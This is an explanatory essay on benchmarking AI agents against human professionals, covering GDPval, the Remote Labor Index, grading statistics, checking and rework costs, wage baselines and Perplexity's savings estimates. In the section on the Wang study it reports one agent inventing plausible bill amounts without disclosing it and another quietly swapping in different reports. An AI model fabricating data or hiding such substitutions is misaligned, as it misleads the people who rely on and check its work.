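That leaves open whether growth is speeding up. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data, including a steady exponential, an accelerating curve and one that levels off, and all four fit the past equally well. The 50% horizon reaches one working month in September 2028 on the steady exponential and in November 2027 on the accelerating curve. It reaches 125 years of human work, a length that one forecasting model associates with fully automated coding, in July 2032 and December 2029 respectively. One of METR's authors replied that a steady exponential or something slightly faster would probably fit best if the data went back to 2019. Moss treated the human times as exactly known, so the true range of dates is wider than these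 figures show.

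## What does it mean to match a human's finished work?

Much paid work can't be scored as a clear success or failure, which METR's time horizon requires. Two consultants who prepare slides for the same meeting will hand in different decks, and the client might be happy with either. For such work, evaluators usually ask graders to compare the agent's version with a professional's reference deliverable.

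Two prominent benchmarks of this kind give very different results for the same AI model. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

### How GDPval compares an agent with an expert

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), released by OpenAI in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work. People in these occupations, who include software developers, compliance officers, and audio and video technicians, together earn about $3 trillion a year.

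Professionals with at least four years in the occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own past work. Patwardhan and colleagues add in a later version of the paper that OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten and paid at least $40 an hour. Each task has a request, usually some files to work from, and the deliverable that the expert produced. One task asks for a one-page stage plan showing every microphone and loudspeaker for a touring band. At least three reviewers checked each task, five on average, and the authors revised the tasks in response.

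The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and the published results come from a subset of 220, five per occupation. A professional from the same occupation sees the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranks the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't fully blind, because some models' output was recognisable. Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

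| Model | Results published | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The 2026 rates come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models in the first round, at 47.6%. The original paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which the later version corrected to just under half.

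Newer models have no comparable figure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, lists no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, still uses the 220 tasks, but it compares AI models with one another. It gives them Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often each will beat the other. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 version of the scale placed human experts' work at about 1,000. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* instead fixes the score of one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, which shows how far it is ahead of DeepSeek's model but not how it compares with a person.

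### Ties and disagreements between graders

If an agent is exactly as good as the professional and graders never declare a tie, the agent should win 50% of comparisons. If ties count as successes, its expected success rate rises to (1 + t) ÷ 2, where t is the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Wins only | Wins and ties | Wins plus half the ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 55% | 50% |
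| 20% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 65% | 50% |

An agent can reach 50% on the win-or-tie rate while its work is still somewhat worse than the professional's, because ties count as much as wins. If each tie counts as half a win, a score of 50% means the agent and the professional did equally well, however many ties there are. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so readers can calculate the half-credit figure.

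Graders also disagree about which piece is better. Patwardhan and colleagues score a loss for the AI as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement between human graders averaged about 71%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. Agreement between OpenAI's automated grader and the human graders was 66%.

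A simple model shows how this affects the win rate. Suppose there are no ties and each grader picks the better piece with probability a. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 0.71 when a is about 0.82. If the agent's work is really better on a share x of tasks, its measured win rate is

0.82x + 0.18(1 − x)

An agent that is really better on a third of tasks would score 39%, and one that is better on every task would score 82%. Disagreement pulls win rates towards 50%, which overstates the performance of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. Real graders are more accurate than this when the difference is obvious. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons, below the 18% expected under the model for an agent that is never better.

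### What checking does to the savings

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time and money AI could save on the 220 tasks. The experts who wrote the tasks took an estimated 404 minutes on average, based on times they reported themselves and reviewers checked. At the median wage for each occupation, the human work cost $361 per task. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast and cost 1/474 as much, which implies about four and a half minutes and $0.76 per task.

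That comparison assumes that someone uses the AI's output without reading it. In a more realistic procedure, an expert asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is then

M + R + (1 − w)H

- M is the cost of running the model.
- R is the cost of the review, which averaged $86 for 109 minutes of an expert's time.
- w is the model's win rate against the human deliverable.
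- H is the cost of the human doing the task.

For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39%, the cost is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. The human-only cost of $361 is 1.18 times as much. The next table gives this ratio, so a figure below 1 means that using the AI raises the cost.

| Model | Win rate | No checking | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
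| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o looks like the best bargain by a factor of about four if nobody checks its work, but it is the worst when an expert does, because the expert usually ends up doing the task anyway after the review. A single try saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 24% for GPT-5's costs, and saves time only if w is greater than about 28%. In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough.

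The saving depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The calculation assumes the expert redoes every task on which the human deliverable won. But when other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. They preferred the model's version in about 23% of cases and mostly found the rest usable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic ones, the cost would fall to about $151 and the ratio would rise from 1.18 to 2.4.

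The choice of human time matters less. The same paper gives two average times for these 220 tasks, 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) and 9.49 hours. Using the longer one raises the speedup after one try from 1.12x to 1.24x.

The cost ratio of 1.18 leaves out two costs. The first is review of the human's work, which many firms would also pay for. Adding $86 for review to every human deliverable, including those that replace failed AI work, raises the ratio to 1.24. The second is the damage from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses. About 3% of GPT-5's losses, or roughly one in 55 of all its deliverables, were catastrophic. Examples of catastrophic mistakes include a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

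As models improve, the cost of review limits the savings. If a model won 84.9% of the time and otherwise cost the same as GPT-5, each task would cost about $141, including $86 for review. Even a model that never lost could cut the cost of the work by a factor of only 4.2 unless reviews became shorter or rarer.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses work that people had already sold. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the data company Scale AI. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for $41 on average. They added some work from other sources and ended up with 240 projects. Each includes a client's brief, input files, the finished deliverable, and the time and price that the professional reported.

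The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. They took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633, with a median of $200.

Three evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's, and the majority decides. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report four measures:

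- The automation rate is the percentage of projects that the agent passes.
- The Elo score also draws on comparisons between two agents' deliverables, in which evaluators judge which is closer to finished. The human score is fixed at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.
- Dollars earned is the total price that the freelancers charged for the projects the agent passes.
- Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable deliverable for each one, whether human or AI.

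In an invented example, three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 from a freelancer. An agent passes the first two, at costs of $5 and $20, and fails the third. Its automation rate is 67% and it earns $300 of the possible $1,000. The buyer pays $5 + $20 + $700 = $725, so autoflation is 27.5%. If the agent's second deliverable had cost $250, the buyer would have hired the freelancer for that project, and autoflation would be only 9.5%. The automation rate and dollars earned would not change.

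In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, a smaller share (1.2%) because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Its Elo score was 509. Under the usual formula, a player with that score beats a player rated 1,000 about 5.6% of the time, roughly twice the automation rate.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Comparing this with GDPval's 71% is misleading because almost all the projects failed, which makes agreement easy. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

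The latest results are from July 2026.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous leader) | 4.2% |

These figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1% for Fable 5, which differs from the Center's figure by less than one project. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better set-up, in which the three newest models could use up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

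The budget was up to $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Half of the freelancers charged $200 or less, so on the cheapest projects a successful run could cost more than the freelancer charged and would then add nothing to autoflation.

### Why GPT-5.5 scores 85% on one benchmark and 6% on the other

| | GDPval (220 tasks) | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
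| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, video, audio, web apps |
| Graders' question | Which deliverable is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this? |
| Average grading time | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5.5's result | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Task length probably accounts for little of the gap. On GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. Within the Remote Labor Index, however, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were flat or rose slightly as jobs took humans longer. No model could do some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but models needed only minutes for some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours.

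The benchmarks also differ little in how much context they provide. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. But the freelance projects also come with a complete brief and the necessary files, and Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that tasks in both benchmarks are so self-contained that high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. Context helps explain why both scores may overstate what an agent would do in an office, but it explains little of the large gap between them.

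The kind of output explains much more. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and 3D views in which a house looked different from one image to the next. Their few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation, and the last two could also have been GDPval tasks.

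Win rates also vary widely by file type within GDPval. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 14% on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint slides. The tasks also come from different occupations, so the format may not be the whole cause.

GDPval's pass standard is stricter than the Remote Labor Index's in some cases and looser in others. A usable deliverable that is slightly weaker than the expert's loses on GDPval, but it can pass on the Remote Labor Index, where an agent fails only if a reasonable client would reject the work. But a freelance project on the Remote Labor Index often needs several files that fit together, and one missing or broken file can make the whole project fail. A GDPval deliverable with a similar flaw could still win if the expert's version had a worse one.

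The result also depends on the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The center set the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and untextured, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for comparing agents with each other than with people.

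### A second professional as a control

Neither benchmark measures how a second human would do against the first. In a control, another professional would do the same tasks, and graders would compare the results with the reference deliverables under the same blind procedure. The second professional's win-or-tie rate would be the human baseline for the agent's rate.

If two professionals are equally good and equally prepared, the second would be expected to match or beat the first's GDPval reference at a rate of (1 + t) ÷ 2, where t is the share of ties. But the reference probably has an advantage, because the professional who produced it also wrote the request and knew what a good answer looked like, and the task then went through several rounds of review. Claude Opus 4.1's rate of 47.6% in September 2025 was above human level if a second expert would match or beat the reference in 40% of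 comparisons, but well below it if the expert would do so in 60%.

This control would be affordable. At the paper's average costs, a second deliverable for each of the 220 tasks would cost about $79,000, and three graders per task would add $57,000.

On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer as good as the first should score far above 50%, because both can satisfy the same brief. The second freelancer might pass 90% of projects, or only 60%, since clients differ in taste and freelancers may have sold the researchers their better work. Fable 5's 15.8% would be about a sixth of the human rate if that rate were 90%, and about a quarter if it were 60%. The human Elo score of 1,000 also describes the particular deliverables in the collection, so a typical freelancer who attempted the same projects could score lower.

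### An average worker's piece or a top worker's

The win rate also depends on how good the reference is. An agent exactly as good as the experts would beat a single expert's work 50% of the time. If three experts do the task and the reference is the best of their three versions, the agent would win only 25% of the time, because each of the four versions is equally likely to be the best.

The model behind Elo ratings extends this to agents that are better or worse than the experts. An agent's odds of beating the best of k pieces are its odds of beating one piece, divided by k. GPT-5.5's 84.9% means odds of 5.6 to 1, so its odds against the best of three experts would be 1.9 to 1, or 65%. The same rule can estimate an agent's odds against an ordinary worker. GDPval's experts had 14 years' experience on average and passed a demanding selection process, so their work is probably better than an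 ordinary worker's. The first row of the next table assumes that one expert's piece is as good as the best of three ordinary workers' pieces. The rule doesn't account for ties, so the figures are approximate.

| Reference deliverable | Agent equal to the experts | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary worker's piece | 75% | 73% | 94% |
| One expert's piece (as measured) | 50% | 48% | 85% |
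| Best of three experts' pieces | 25% | 23% | 65% |
| Best of ten experts' pieces | 9% | 8% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.1 is well ahead of an ordinary worker, about level with one expert and far behind the best of three experts. The differences between the rows would probably be smaller with real graders, because people who agree only 71% of the time can't reliably tell an excellent piece from a very good one.

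A stricter human baseline changes the date at which AI matches people less than it changes the percentages. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the best win-or-tie rate rose from 47.6% to 84.9%, so the odds grew about sixfold, or doubled every 2.7 months. A reference as good as the best of three experts' pieces would divide the odds by three. At that pace, AI would match people about four months later. The two rates come from single models made by different companies, so the delay could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

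## How much cheaper is the agent, and compared with whose pay?

Many published cost comparisons report only the naive cost ratio, a ÷ H, where a is the cost of running the agent and H is the cost of a person doing the job. They leave out how often a buyer could use the agent's work. Graders' verdicts on finished work show this.

### What checking and rework add

GDPval's cost analysis added the cost of checking the agent's work and redoing whatever the checker rejects. If checking costs r and the checker accepts an output with probability p, the expected cost of each job is

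a + r + (1 − p)H

The agent saves money only if a + r is less than pH.

Suppose a person does a job in four hours at $50 an hour, so H is $200. An agent run costs $5, checking the output takes half an hour ($25), and the checker accepts 60% of outputs. A person redoes the rest. The naive ratio is 5/200, or 2.5%. The expected cost is 5 + 25 + 0.4 × 200 = $110, or 55% of the human cost. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

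| Change to the example | Naive cost ratio | Ratio with checking and rework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 55% |
| The person needs 2 hours, not 4 | 5% | 70% |
| The worker and the checker earn $15 an hour | 8.3% | 61% |
| The worker earns $15 and the checker $50 | 8.3% | 90% |
| Checking takes 2 hours | 2.5% | 93% |
| The checker accepts 90% of outputs | 2.5% | 25% |
| The agent is free | 0% | 53% |

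Dividing the formula by H shows why some changes matter more than others:

cost ratio = a ÷ H + r ÷ H + (1 − p)

In the original example, the three parts are 2.5%, 12.5% and 40%. If the worker and the checker earn the same wage, a lower wage also makes checking cheaper, so only the first part rises. Cutting the wage from $50 to $15 more than triples the naive ratio but raises the full ratio by only six percentage points. A faster worker has a larger effect, because the job becomes cheaper while checking takes as long as before. The share of rejected work matters most, and it doesn't depend on the wage or working time chosen.

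The time needed to check an agent's work is easy to underestimate. In *Work Agents*, Xu and colleagues describe research which found that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human assessment to meet the same standard. In one example, an agent whose work takes 15 minutes to check has a full ratio of 49%, while an equally accurate one whose work takes an hour to check has a ratio of 68%. Writing the request also takes time. In a survey of engineers in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 21% described the time spent prompting and steering agents, and 18% described the time spent verifying their output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. The survey's question about hours saved left out the time engineers spent on AI-generated material from colleagues.

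Even after checking, p is the chance that someone accepts the work, which can be higher than the chance that the work is right. *Agent经济学拐点*, a Chinese-language article by 赵, reports an example from Fabrizio Serafini, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z. An agent reads "net 60" in a contract (payment due in 60 days) as "net 30" and enters it in the company's accounts. The entry looks normal until a wrong invoice goes out. If one output in 50 contained a hidden mistake that cost $2,000 to fix, the expected cost of each job would rise by $40, and the ratio in the earlier example would rise from 55% to 75%.

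### When people fail too

The formula so far assumes that the person always succeeds. Suppose instead that someone also checks the human work and accepts it with probability q, and that another person redoes any rejected work under the same conditions. Getting one acceptable piece takes 1 ÷ q attempts on average, so it costs (H + r) ÷ q. With this as the human baseline, the ratio becomes

cost ratio = q(a + r) ÷ (H + r) + (1 − p)

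If the checker accepts 80% of the human work in the example, the ratio falls from 55% to 51%. The correction is small because most of the agent's cost comes from its own failures.

The correction for human failures is much larger when the agent costs nearly as much as the person. Serafini estimates that an agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots costs $6–8 an hour to run, and that offshore office staff in India cost about $10 an hour. He also cites a test of desktop tasks on which the best model completed 85% and people about 72%. If an agent at $7 an hour works as fast as an Indian worker at $10, and checking an hour's work costs $1, the agent costs 95% as much as the worker when human failures are ignored. The figure falls to 67% if the worker fails as often as the people in the test.

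Both assumptions are rough. The people who took the test weren't offshore staff, and an agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person. An hourly comparison like Serafini's is meaningful only once someone has measured how much work each does in an hour.

### What an hour of human work costs

Most American cost comparisons use wages published by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a median wage of $24.51 an hour for May 2025. The mean was higher, at $33.54, because high earners pull it up. These figures exclude overtime pay, employers' spending on benefits, and self-employed workers, who include most freelancers.

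Employers pay more than the wage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts private employers' average cost at $46.89 an hour in June 2026. Wages made up $32.82 of this and benefits $14.07, as Rosanes notes in *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits*. The total is 1.9 times the median wage. Benefits raise the cost by a factor of 1.43, and most of the remaining gap exists because the mean wage is higher than the median. These figures exclude office space, software and managers' time.

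Benefits are 30% of the total cost of an employee but add 43% to the wage, and the two percentages are easy to confuse. Serafini estimates that American back-office staff cost $30–45 an hour. He starts from a customer service worker's median wage of $20.59 and adds about 30% for benefits and overhead, but this gives only $27. If benefits are instead 30% of the total cost, the figure is about $29, still just below his range.

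Freelancers can cost much less. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that Upwork staff built from jobs on the company's marketplace. The expert freelancers who wrote its marking criteria and graded the work had earned a little over $1 million across 96,000 hours, or about $10 an hour, which is close to Serafini's offshore price. By contrast, the AI researchers whom Jaffe and Sherburn hired for TasteVal earned $119 an hour, and a consulting firm may charge several times that. The next table shows the cost of the same four-hour job at each rate. The agent still costs $5, the checker earns the same rate as the worker, and the other assumptions are the same as in the original example.

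| Price of human labour | Per hour | Human cost ÷ agent cost | Ratio with checking and rework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore office worker | $10 | 8 | 65% |
| Expert freelancer on Upwork | about $10.40 | 8.3 | 65% |
| Median US wage | $24.51 | 20 | 58% |
| Average cost to a US private employer | $46.89 | 38 | 55% |
| Specialist contractor | $119 | 95 | 54% |
| Consulting firm (invented rate) | $300 | 240 | 53% |

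The naive comparison can make the agent look 8 times or 240 times cheaper than a person, depending only on whose pay the evaluator chooses. Using the higher of the two official US pay figures instead of the lower nearly doubles this apparent advantage. Once the comparison includes checking and rework, the agent costs 53% to 65% as much as a person at every pay rate.

The savings also depend on occupation. The median marketing manager earned $80.19 an hour in May 2025 and the median human resources specialist $36.51, so a benchmark with more managers' tasks will show larger savings. The median accountant earned $81,680 a year in May 2024, or about $39 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding benefits in the average proportion to wages would raise the 49-fold cost gap in Mercor's accounting study to 70-fold.

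The hourly rate and the hours should describe the same person. A $10-an-hour worker who takes ten hours costs $100, about the same as a median earner who takes four. A $300-an-hour consultant who finishes in 40 minutes costs $200, the same as the $50-an-hour worker in the original example. GDPval's cost analysis instead multiplies the hours of experts with 14 years' experience by the median wage in their occupation. If experts are faster and better paid than the median worker, the result is lower than the cost of either.

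An evaluator can also use a price for the whole job, which requires no estimate of hours. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* records both the measured time and an estimated market price for each of its office tasks. A price suits a client who would otherwise hire a freelancer, since the client saves the whole fee by using the agent. But if an agent saves a salaried bookkeeper three hours a week, the company still pays the same salary, and it gains only if the bookkeeper does something useful with the time or the company eventually employs fewer people. Xu and colleagues similarly warn against equating working hours or pay with economic return.

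### A low price and a low success rate

One of the most cited cost comparisons, *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), used prices from Upwork. The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study compared people and agents on 16 tasks, including checking attendance records, matching invoices and designing a company's landing page. The researchers hired three workers for each task, screened them on their portfolios and client ratings, and let them use any tools. The workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, which is about an hour's pay at the US median wage and well below GDPval's average of $361 for longer tasks.

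An agent based on GPT-4o cost $0.94 a task and one based on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, which is 96.2% and 90.4% less than the workers charged. If the workers had charged four times as much, the savings would have been 99.1% and 97.6%, and people would have cost about 105 and 41 times as much as the agents instead of 26 and 10 times. When an agent is very cheap, the percentage saved changes little even if the human baseline changes a lot.

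The agents also took 88.3% less time than the people on the tasks that both completed. But their success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower, and the cost figures cover all the tasks, including those the agents failed. Wang and colleagues also measured how far each agent got through the steps a person would take. The two agents with published costs got 68.5% and 77.7% of the way on average, and in some runs they stalled while looking for the right files. They cost less partly because they stopped early.

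Wang and colleagues say that people may still need to check the agents' work, but they don't estimate what this would cost. Suppose checking each piece of the Claude-based agent's work cost $5, and a person had to redo half of the pieces at the human price of $24.79. The expected cost would be 2.39 + 5 + 0.5 × 24.79, or about $19.80 per piece. That is 20% less than the human price, compared with 90% less if no checking or rework were needed. If checking cost more than about $10 per piece, or 24 minutes at the median US wage, the agent would save nothing.

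The agents' mistakes also made checking harder. One agent couldn't read photographed bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another struggled to read the company reports it was given and used different ones from the web. A reviewer who skims either result might notice nothing wrong, and checking every figure against the original bills means redoing much of the job.

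About a quarter of the human work in the study involved AI tools, so the baseline is freelancers who could use AI. People who used AI for particular steps were 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The second figure is weak evidence, because the reported percentages imply that only about three of the 48 workers handed over the whole task, and Wang and colleagues suspect that less skilled workers were more likely to do so.

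### Which option is best as a job becomes more valuable

The formula with rework assumes that the buyer always ends up with a good result. Yi and colleagues consider what happens if a failed job is worth nothing and nobody redoes it. A way of doing the job that succeeds with probability s and costs c then has an expected net value of

sV − c

where V is the value of a successful result. Comparing a cheap, less reliable option (L) with an expensive, more reliable one (H), the two are equally good when

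V = (c_H − c_L) ÷ (s_H − s_L)

Above that value, the more reliable option is better. Yi and colleagues conclude that AI alone is best for low-value jobs, AI with human feedback for medium-value jobs, and a person alone for the most valuable jobs.

Yi and colleagues tested agents working alone and with expert feedback on 322 simple, fixed-price jobs. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job, and an agent had to meet every critical and important one. The agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 completed 39.8% of jobs alone and 51.2% after experts commented on some of its failures and it tried again. For GPT-5, the figures were 19.6% and 33.5%. The agents never retried without feedback, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone.

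This example combines the Claude figures with invented ones to show where the boundaries fall. In it, the agent costs $1 a job, expert help costs another $15, and a person working alone succeeds 95% of the time.

| Price of the person | AI alone is best | AI with human help is best | A person alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Below $89 | Never | Above $89 |
| $100 | Below $132 | $132 to $192 | Above $192 |
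| $200 | Below $132 | $132 to $420 | Above $420 |

Raising the person's price from $100 to $200 more than doubles the job value at which a person becomes the best choice. When the person costs $50, no job is best done by AI with human help. Yi and colleagues call their economic model illustrative and say its boundaries will shift with the AI model, the type of task and the cost of labour. The experts graded only agents' work, with or without human help, so they didn't measure how often people would meet the same criteria.

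The model also gives a failure a value of zero, although a failure can do harm. If every failure costs the buyer D, each boundary falls by D. If the person costs $100 and each failure costs $50, the person becomes the best choice for jobs worth more than $142 instead of $192.

Yi and colleagues leave out a fourth option, in which the agent goes first and a person redoes whatever the checker rejects. In the example with a $100 person, if the $15 of expert time is spent on checking and the checker catches every failure, this option costs $76 on average and succeeds 97% of the time, so it is cheaper and more reliable than a person alone, however valuable the job. If the checker misses one failure in ten, a person alone is better only for jobs worth more than about $800. The value above which a job should go straight to a person therefore depends heavily on how easy the agent's mistakes are to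 spot.

### Perplexity's 94%

Perplexity, an AI search company, has the most favourable figures for work that real users delegated. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared its agent, Computer, with its search assistant, Search, using 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user had sent almost the same opening request to both. They estimated that Computer cut the time needed from 269 minutes to 36 and the cost by 94%. PPC Land, in *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, points out that three of the four authors work for Perplexity and that the study tested no competing products. It also calls the matching a strength, because people tend to give agents harder work than they give chatbots.

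The baseline is a person who uses Search for research and does everything else by hand. Nobody timed such a person. Yang, in a post also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, describes three ways of estimating the time:

- The researchers listed the actions that Computer had taken, apart from searching, and assumed how long an experienced person would need for each. The 269 minutes come from this method.
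- A language model read the requests and estimated how long a skilled professional would need.
- Twenty-five Computer users recalled how long such work used to take them. Their answers implied that Computer was between 5 and 300 times faster.

The first method assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent, but an agent may take steps a person would skip. The interviews probably favour Computer, since they covered only people who had chosen to keep using it.

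The study used official US wages for May 2025 and assumed ten minutes of human oversight per task. The remaining 6% of the cost equals about 16 minutes of the person's pay. Ten of those minutes cover oversight, so the machine itself costs about as much as six minutes of work. Yang says someone using Search would have to finish the other steps in under 20 minutes to match Computer's cost.

Yang reports that, on average, Computer would still be cheaper if the human times were 16 times too long, or if oversight took up to 260 minutes. However, Yang tests the two assumptions separately, and smaller errors would matter more if both were wrong. If the human times were four times too long, the job would take a person 67 minutes. If oversight also took 50 minutes, Computer would cost the equivalent of about 56 minutes' pay, a saving of about 16%.

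The reported tests don't vary wages, but that omission matters little. A lower wage reduces the cost of both the person's work and the oversight, so only the machine's cost rises relative to the person's. If pay were a quarter as high, the saving would fall from 94% to about 87%.

The tests also leave out failed work, which matters far more. The calculation treats every Computer session as a finished job (p = 1). If people had to redo one task in five, the saving would fall from 94% to 74%, and if they had to redo two in five, to 54%.

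The study measured quality by how often a user's next message showed dissatisfaction, for example by correcting the answer or repeating the request. This happened after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search. These rates can't be used to estimate p because, as PPC Land notes, a user who accepts a polished but flawed result counts as satisfied. Grading a sample of the finished work would give a usable estimate.

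Some of the work has no human cost to compare with. Yang reports that 23% of requests to Computer included a kind of work that the same users had never attempted with Search. If someone would never have hired a person to build a dashboard, the agent doesn't save them the price of one, but it is still worthwhile if the dashboard is worth more than the cost of running the agent and checking its work. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 24% of engineers named exploration and a wider range of tasks as the agent's main value, while 59% said their week's tasks had produced experiments and learning with no tangible value yet. Pricing all of that at an engineer's wage would credit the agent with savings on work nobody would otherwise have paid for.

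## At what budget does a human become the better buy?

The cost ratios so far use a single price and quality of work for the agent, even when they include review and rework. But a buyer can spend more or less on either the agent or the human. Another $100 might pay for twenty more agent runs or two more hours of a person's work, and the two rarely improve the result by the same amount.

Many benchmarks compare agents and people on very unequal budgets. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its creator estimates that each problem would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce published research, people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had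 four times as long. joelbkr considers this defensible for April 2025, because models at the time stopped improving after a few hours. Models a year later could probably make good use of a much larger budget.

### Where the curves cross

In a review of ways to measure agents, METR describes each worker, human or AI, by a curve of score against spending. On most tasks today, the agent's curve rises quickly and then flattens, while the human curve keeps rising. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people would with the same money.

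Suppose a company wants to make a program run faster. People charge c dollars for each 1% of improvement, so x dollars' worth of their work yields x ÷ c per cent. The agent's improvement is k times the square root of its spending. The two are equal when

k√x = x ÷ c, which gives x = (kc)²

With c = $2,500 and k = 0.02, the curves cross at $2,500.

| Budget | Gain from people | Gain from the agent | What people would charge for the agent's gain | Agent's cost ratio |
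|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.2% | $500 | 0.2 |
| $625 | 0.25% | 0.5% | $1,250 | 0.5 |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% | $2,500 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 4% | 2% | $5,000 | 2 |

The same agent costs a fifth as much as people or twice as much, depending on how large an improvement the company wants, so a single cost ratio per task can mislead.

If people charged half as much, $1,250 per 1%, the horizon would fall by three quarters to $625, because we assume the agent's gain grows with the square root of spending. If the gain instead grows with spending raised to the power a, the horizon is (kc)^(1/(1 − a)). Each agent in the next table starts with a horizon of $2,500.

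| Agent's curve | a | Horizon after the human price halves |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches its limit at once | 0 | $1,250 |
| Fourth root of spending | 0.25 | $990 |
| Square root of spending | 0.5 | $625 |
| Almost proportional to spending | 0.8 | $78 |

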